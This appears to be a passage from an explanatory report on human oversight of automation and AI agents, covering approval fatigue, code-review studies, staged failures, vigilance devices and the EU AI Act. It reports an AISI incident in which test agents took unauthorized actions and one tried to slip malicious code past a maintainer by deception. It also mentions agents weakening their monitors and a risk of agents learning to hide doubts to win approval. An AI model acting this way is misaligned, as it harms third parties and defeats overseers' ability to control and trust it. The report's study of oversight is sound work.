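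Human approval could do better than the classifier in these cases, because a project's owner might notice a prompt to delete a colleague's files. The planted-command study can't show whether it would, since the testers had no colleagues' files to protect. But it seems better for the owner to state the limit once at the start than to hope to spot the one bad prompt among a hundred. Baum and colleagues recommended the same for the research leader whose agent turned away students.

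### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents gradually destroy the abilities people need to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe, following a changing plan and reading technical detail that arrives faster than they can absorb it. They tire, fall back on quick impressions and approve without paying attention. Over time, they also lose skill, as Bainbridge described.

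Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk and not as something they have observed. Suppose a developer immediately approves plans with short, confident summaries but sends back plans that list several doubts. If the company treats approval as a sign of good work when it trains the next agent, that agent may learn to mention fewer doubts. People then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals become still less informative.

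One argument is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The counterargument is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. Another argument is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably share people's aims. The response is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's ratings won't achieve it if the raters have stopped paying attention.

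Mitchell and colleagues' argument about fatigue is well supported, and Anthropic makes much the same point, but they propose different remedies. Anthropic takes the tired person out of the approval step, while Mitchell and colleagues want to design agents and workplaces around what people need to supervise well, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But fatigue from approval prompts is also a reason to have fewer of them. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, since they would let machines check whatever doesn't need human judgement. They also propose planting known errors to see whether people notice, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers.

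Their claim about lasting damage is less well supported. Much of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts and from research on AI use in general, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. The colonoscopy studies show that a loss of skill is hard to establish even where clinics record every procedure. If the loss is real, automated approval won't prevent it, and could speed it up by leaving people even less involved in the work.

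### Reviewing finished work

A command can be safe to run and still be part of a program that gives wrong answers. Even in auto mode, the user usually still has to decide whether the finished work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six people who knew Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests didn't detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

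People fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a usable result. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that their program was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required tests, but their extra checks often couldn't have revealed the fault. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't show this, and neither would asking the agent in general terms to check its own code. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

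Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down. In 40 cases people tested something relevant to the task, and in 35 of these the test exposed the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more by less direct means. Checking failed most often at the start, when people had to think of what might be wrong before they had evidence of a problem.

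Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent faults, compared with 17 percent for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that using agents is enough to make people better at supervising them. People improved from 28 percent in the first round of tasks to 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but feedback on their mistakes may also have helped.

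A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. Still, it fits the engine experiments, in which people checked less when the computer's performance never seemed to change.

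The agent in this study made more errors than a good modern one would, with faults in four of its six programs. Those faults would also have harmed no one, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to need much effort. People might check more carefully at work, or less carefully if their agent had been right for a month. Either way, people who hand over the approval prompts have more time to review the result, but they don't gain the knowledge needed to review it well.

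### A reviewer who said no

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a computer security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive its maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because of "human vigilance" rather than a reliable technical barrier.

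The case shows that a person can stop something that automated checks have let through, but it isn't a fair test of those checks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. About three days after the behavior began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Automated monitors can also fail in other ways, and monitored agents have sometimes weakened their monitoring.

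The maintainer was also in a much better position than Anthropic's testers. The project was the maintainer's own, the code came from a stranger, and accepting it was a single important decision rather than one of a long series of prompts. People probably review much better under those conditions. But this was one refusal, and nobody knows how many other maintainers would have accepted the code.

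## Measures that keep people attentive and able to intervene

The maintainer who refused the agent's malicious code knew the project, had time to read the change and had the power to reject it. Designers, employers and regulators have tried various ways to give others the same advantages.

### Training with staged failures

Warning people that a machine can fail does much less than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could make mistakes. For about half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure these students knew about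 both misses.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice it in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses. The latter group had also checked more while the aid was silent, calling up about 19 readings a minute instead of 14.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, similar shares of the two groups failed to notice (22 and 18 percent). The first group had apparently learned from a single failure what the second had learned in training. Staged failures in training therefore help mainly with the first real failure, which matters in an aircraft because that failure may be fatal.

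Training with misses did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the readings more often when the aid reported no fault. Trainers therefore need to stage both misses and wrong diagnoses. Even that may not be enough, because about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had already called up all the readings they needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong.

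These percentages come from about ten people per group, who took the test on the same day as the training. Someone who sees several failures in training and then none for a year may well go back to checking less.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports deal with this problem by continuing the exercise during normal work. From time to time, software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software immediately tells the screener that the item was fake if they report it, and also tells them if they miss it.

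Showing people fake threats makes threats seem less rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Wolfe's laboratory later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets once they became rare again. The bursts work largely by making people more willing to report a target, so they also produce more false alarms.

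Fake threats also let an airport measure how well its screeners detect threats, which it can't do with real ones because they are far too rare. Suppose the software shows a screener ten fakes per shift. If she finds 140 of the 200 she sees over 20 shifts, her detection rate for such items is 70 percent, give or take about six points. But screeners may learn to recognise the images in the software's library, and a high score doesn't show that they would notice a kind of bomb unlike those in it.

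### Returning the task to people

A more direct way to keep people attentive is to make them do the task themselves now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this in a flight simulation like the one in the engine-gauge experiments. In the first 40 minutes, people caught few of the computer's failures. One group then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly switched to manual. Both groups caught significantly more failures once the computer took over again. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show how often people would need to repeat the manual task.

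More faults go unnoticed during turns at manual monitoring if the computer stops monitoring. In the 1993 engine experiment, people and the better computer together caught about 92 percent of faults, while people working by hand caught about 75 percent. Suppose people worked by hand for ten minutes in every 50. To make up for the faults they missed in those ten minutes, they would have to catch about 66 percent of the computer's misses the rest of the time, instead of 33 percent. If the computer caught 99 percent of faults, even catching everything it missed would not make up the loss. Designers can avoid most of this loss by leaving the computer on and having it alert the person only to faults they have missed.

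Johnson pooled studies of systems that shift work between people and machines as conditions change, and found a modest improvement in how well people noticed and handled failures (0.30 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.55). These systems also take work away from overloaded people, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of handing tasks back. Shifts worked best when the person's state, such as high workload, triggered them, and least well when poor performance did, perhaps because people experienced those shifts as a reprimand.

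None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, so they don't show whether regular practice prevents the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, though it seems an obvious remedy. Two studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from ordinary automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

### Making people answerable

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested another remedy by telling some students working with an imperfect aid that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Being accountable for something else, such as speed, did not help in the same way. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar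 benefit among 52 students identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent of the time, unless they were accountable.

By contrast, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did better. Airline pilots may already feel so responsible for their passengers that an interview with a researcher adds little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable, in which case an airline telling the others that they are responsible wouldn't make them careful.

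What people are held accountable for matters as much as whether they are held accountable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an Australian example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2016 to 2019, a system known as Robodebt compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but managers gave them targets for how many to issue, and many employees processed notices without checking them properly.

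Accountability can even make people defer more. The EDPS points out that employees may be afraid to override a recommendation that later turns out to be right. Employers who want independent judgement therefore have to protect people whose reasonable overrides turn out to be wrong. Loyalty to the employer can also weaken oversight. In a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, people were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

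### Leaving people the part they won't forget

Designers can sometimes keep people involved without training or supervising them. The Ottawa offices saved energy by having a sensor switch the lights off but leaving people to switch them on, which they remembered to do because it was dark.

The same division could work elsewhere. A bank could ask a customer to enter the amount of each payment, then block a duplicate or remind the customer of a missed one. The customer would still see what everything cost. This division works less well when nothing prompts the person to act. For example, a night guard who had to switch on a burglar alarm every evening would sometimes forget, and nobody would notice until there was a burglary.

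### Devices that check the person

When a job consists mostly of watching, employers can add a machine that checks whether the worker is still responding. Many trains have a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button or pedal at intervals. An older type, the dead man's pedal, requires constant pressure. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, probably had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs seems to have held the pedal down. The train left the track on a curve, killing him and six passengers.

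A button that the driver must press repeatedly would have detected that failure, but pressing it can become a reflex, as with the warning horn at Ladbroke Grove. If the driver has to respond once a minute, a train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour can also cover about 1.7 kilometres before the device detects a problem.

Ships have a slower version, a bridge alarm that international standards require the officer on watch to reset every 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't respond to a light, an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds it sounds where the captain or a backup officer can hear it. This is a good way to detect that an officer has fallen asleep, but only if the system is switched on. In March 2013 the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground off the Farne Islands in northern England after the officer on watch fell asleep alone, and according to British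 investigators, nobody had switched on the bridge alarm.

Such an alarm would not have saved the *Royal Majesty*, because its officers were awake and would have pressed the button every time. A better test of attention would require an answer that only an attentive person could give, such as the depth of water under the ship. But answering takes time, and officers could easily come to resent the test in a crowded harbour.

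Cars increasingly use cameras to check where the driver is looking. Some older systems detect only force on the steering wheel, so a driver can keep one hand on the wheel and read a phone without being detected. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how well they detected inattentive drivers and how they responded. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings assess the safeguards' design, and no crash data yet show that higher-rated systems prevent more crashes.

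In another IIHS study from the same year, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month and received nearly 4,000 reminders to pay attention. They learned to respond sooner, and after the first week the reminders escalated about two-thirds less often. Yet the drivers spent more of the time around the reminders looking away or doing something else. With only 14 drivers, the study is weak evidence about drivers in general, but it shows that fewer escalated reminders need not mean more attention, because people can learn to respond in time without watching the road more closely.

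A camera facing the operator can catch obvious neglect if somebody acts on what it records, but it can't ensure attention, because people can look at a hazard without noticing it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The car had a camera facing the driver, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that managers could review drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did.

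### Who controls the monitor

Even attentive people can do little without some authority over the monitor. Someone has to set its threshold, and misses and false alarms may affect different people. A manufacturer that fears a lawsuit over a missed heartbeat will prefer a sensitive alarm, while the nurses have to work with the noise. A hospital that lets nurses help set the threshold will hear about the problems caused by both kinds of error, though it shouldn't let them turn off alarms just because they are annoying.

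People may also have the right to override a machine but be unable to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

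A person who can correct one decision often cannot see what is wrong with the whole system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient (real-time oversight). A system designer might notice from many reports that the AI is becoming less accurate, and retrain it (systemic oversight). A compliance officer might use patients' reports to require that retraining (compliance oversight). These layers help people catch gradual faults that no single case reveals, but only if each task is assigned to a particular person with enough time to do it. Otherwise everyone can assume that another layer will catch the problem.

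The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording overrides and using the patterns in them to improve both the system and staff training. Organisations should also review some decisions that nobody overrode, because, as with drug alerts, the override rate alone doesn't show how well people are checking.

A monitor should also make its own failure obvious. A smoke alarm chirps when its battery is low, but the take-off warning in the 1987 Detroit crash had no power and was silent. Boeing's 737 MAX had a similar fault. It was supposed to alert the pilots when its two sensors for detecting an approaching stall disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The aircraft's software pushed the nose down when one of these sensors indicated that a stall was close. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed,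 killing 346 people.

The EDPS attributes these crashes partly to overreliance on automation. This explanation doesn't fit the first crash well, because Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Pilots can't over-rely on a system they have never heard of, and they will also have trouble working out how to stop it.

A device can report a flat battery or a broken sensor much more easily than it can recognise a situation it wasn't built for. The EDPS recommends designing systems to stop or hand over to a person in such situations, but warns against assuming that they will. For example, the designers of a welfare system can foresee that an applicant's income records might conflict, so they could have the system refer those claims to a person. But they can't write a rule for a problem nobody has thought of, so someone still has to check cases the system classifies as routine.

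### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these measures into legal duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

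- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

The oversight measures a supplier must provide depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The supplier can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

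In the EU, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. A waiver removes the second check in some of the cases where a mistaken match could do the most harm. It is important that the two people check separately, because they may share the same bias if they both see the system's answer first.

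None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but that summer the European Union postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws.

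The amendment also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. In the spacecraft experiment, most students who received only a warning missed the aid's first failure, so little is lost if the old duty would mostly have produced lectures about automation bias. The loss will be greater if employers also skip the practical exercises that seem to work.

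Another change narrows which AI systems count as safety components. Under the new definition, a system has no safety function if its supplier intends it only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency. But people may depend on a device in ways its supplier didn't intend, such as when a cook leaves the kitchen and relies on the fire alarm.

It will be difficult to check whether a company has met Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show that oversight works, and experiments with human overseers, which are expensive and depend on the setting. For example, a checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, but an inspector would have to stage a failure to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

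### The EDPS's list of mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists 12 assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight, and illustrates each with a case.

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the expected conditions | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
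| It doesn't influence people's judgement | Radiologists followed wrong AI ratings of mammograms |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed |
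| Overseers have the means to override the system | Polish advisers rarely had the time or guidance to do so |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong AI advice led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments |
| Oversight makes up for a flawed system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and doctors often couldn't check them |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a tool for predicting partner violence |
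| Overseers are able to do it | Uber's safety driver was watching television |
| Overseers have the right intentions | Robodebt staff had to meet targets for debt notices |

When 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, their choices became less accurate when wrong advice came with a limited but easily understood explanation. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias. An explanation that is easy to follow can make bad advice more convincing without making it easier to check.

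The list is useful as a warning, but it can't show how often oversight fails, because the EDPS chose cases in which it did. Several of the assumptions are also true in some settings. In the Swedish screening trial, for example, people and machines together found more cancers, but it would be a mistake to assume such a result in a system that nobody has tested.

The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, gives four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also recommends enough time for each review and decent working conditions, citing the example of content moderators who have seconds to judge disturbing images. It advises organisations to treat decisions as automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, even if a person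 signs the decisions.

### Can oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do most of what the policies expect of them. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight gives governments a reason to adopt algorithms they otherwise couldn't defend and lets them blame the overseers when something goes wrong.

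Robodebt's method spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with irregular work could appear to owe money when they didn't. More careful reviewers could have stopped some of the false debts, but the government still needed to abandon the method. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

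One reply is that the AI Act doesn't let a supplier use oversight as an excuse. A system that fails the Act's separate requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and cybersecurity is unlawful however many people watch it. Oversight under Article 14 is meant in particular for the risks that remain after a supplier has met those requirements. This answers Green on paper, but the EDPS warns that organisations may still test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes. Regulators would have to detect this weaker testing.

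Another reply is that weak oversight may be better than none. Advisers who can change a job seeker's category may correct some mistakes, even if they seldom use that power. But this assumes that the government would have used the algorithm without oversight. If it could introduce the algorithm only by promising that advisers would check the results, without that promise job seekers would have dealt with an adviser from the start.

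Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public reviews the plan and decides whether to approve it. His proposal is close to the philosophers' condition that people take part in the decision to delegate and can reverse it. But the process would be slow, and an agency that had to prove its algorithm's merits might keep using a worse manual process that nobody had asked it to justify.

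Staged failures could provide some of the evidence Green asks for. Before the Polish job centres introduced their algorithm, they could have given advisers with a normal workload 200 cases, 40 of them in the wrong category, and counted how many of the 40 they corrected. If the advisers had corrected only four, the government could no longer have presented them as a safeguard. Even if they had corrected 35, the public would still have had to decide whether to sort unemployed people this way.
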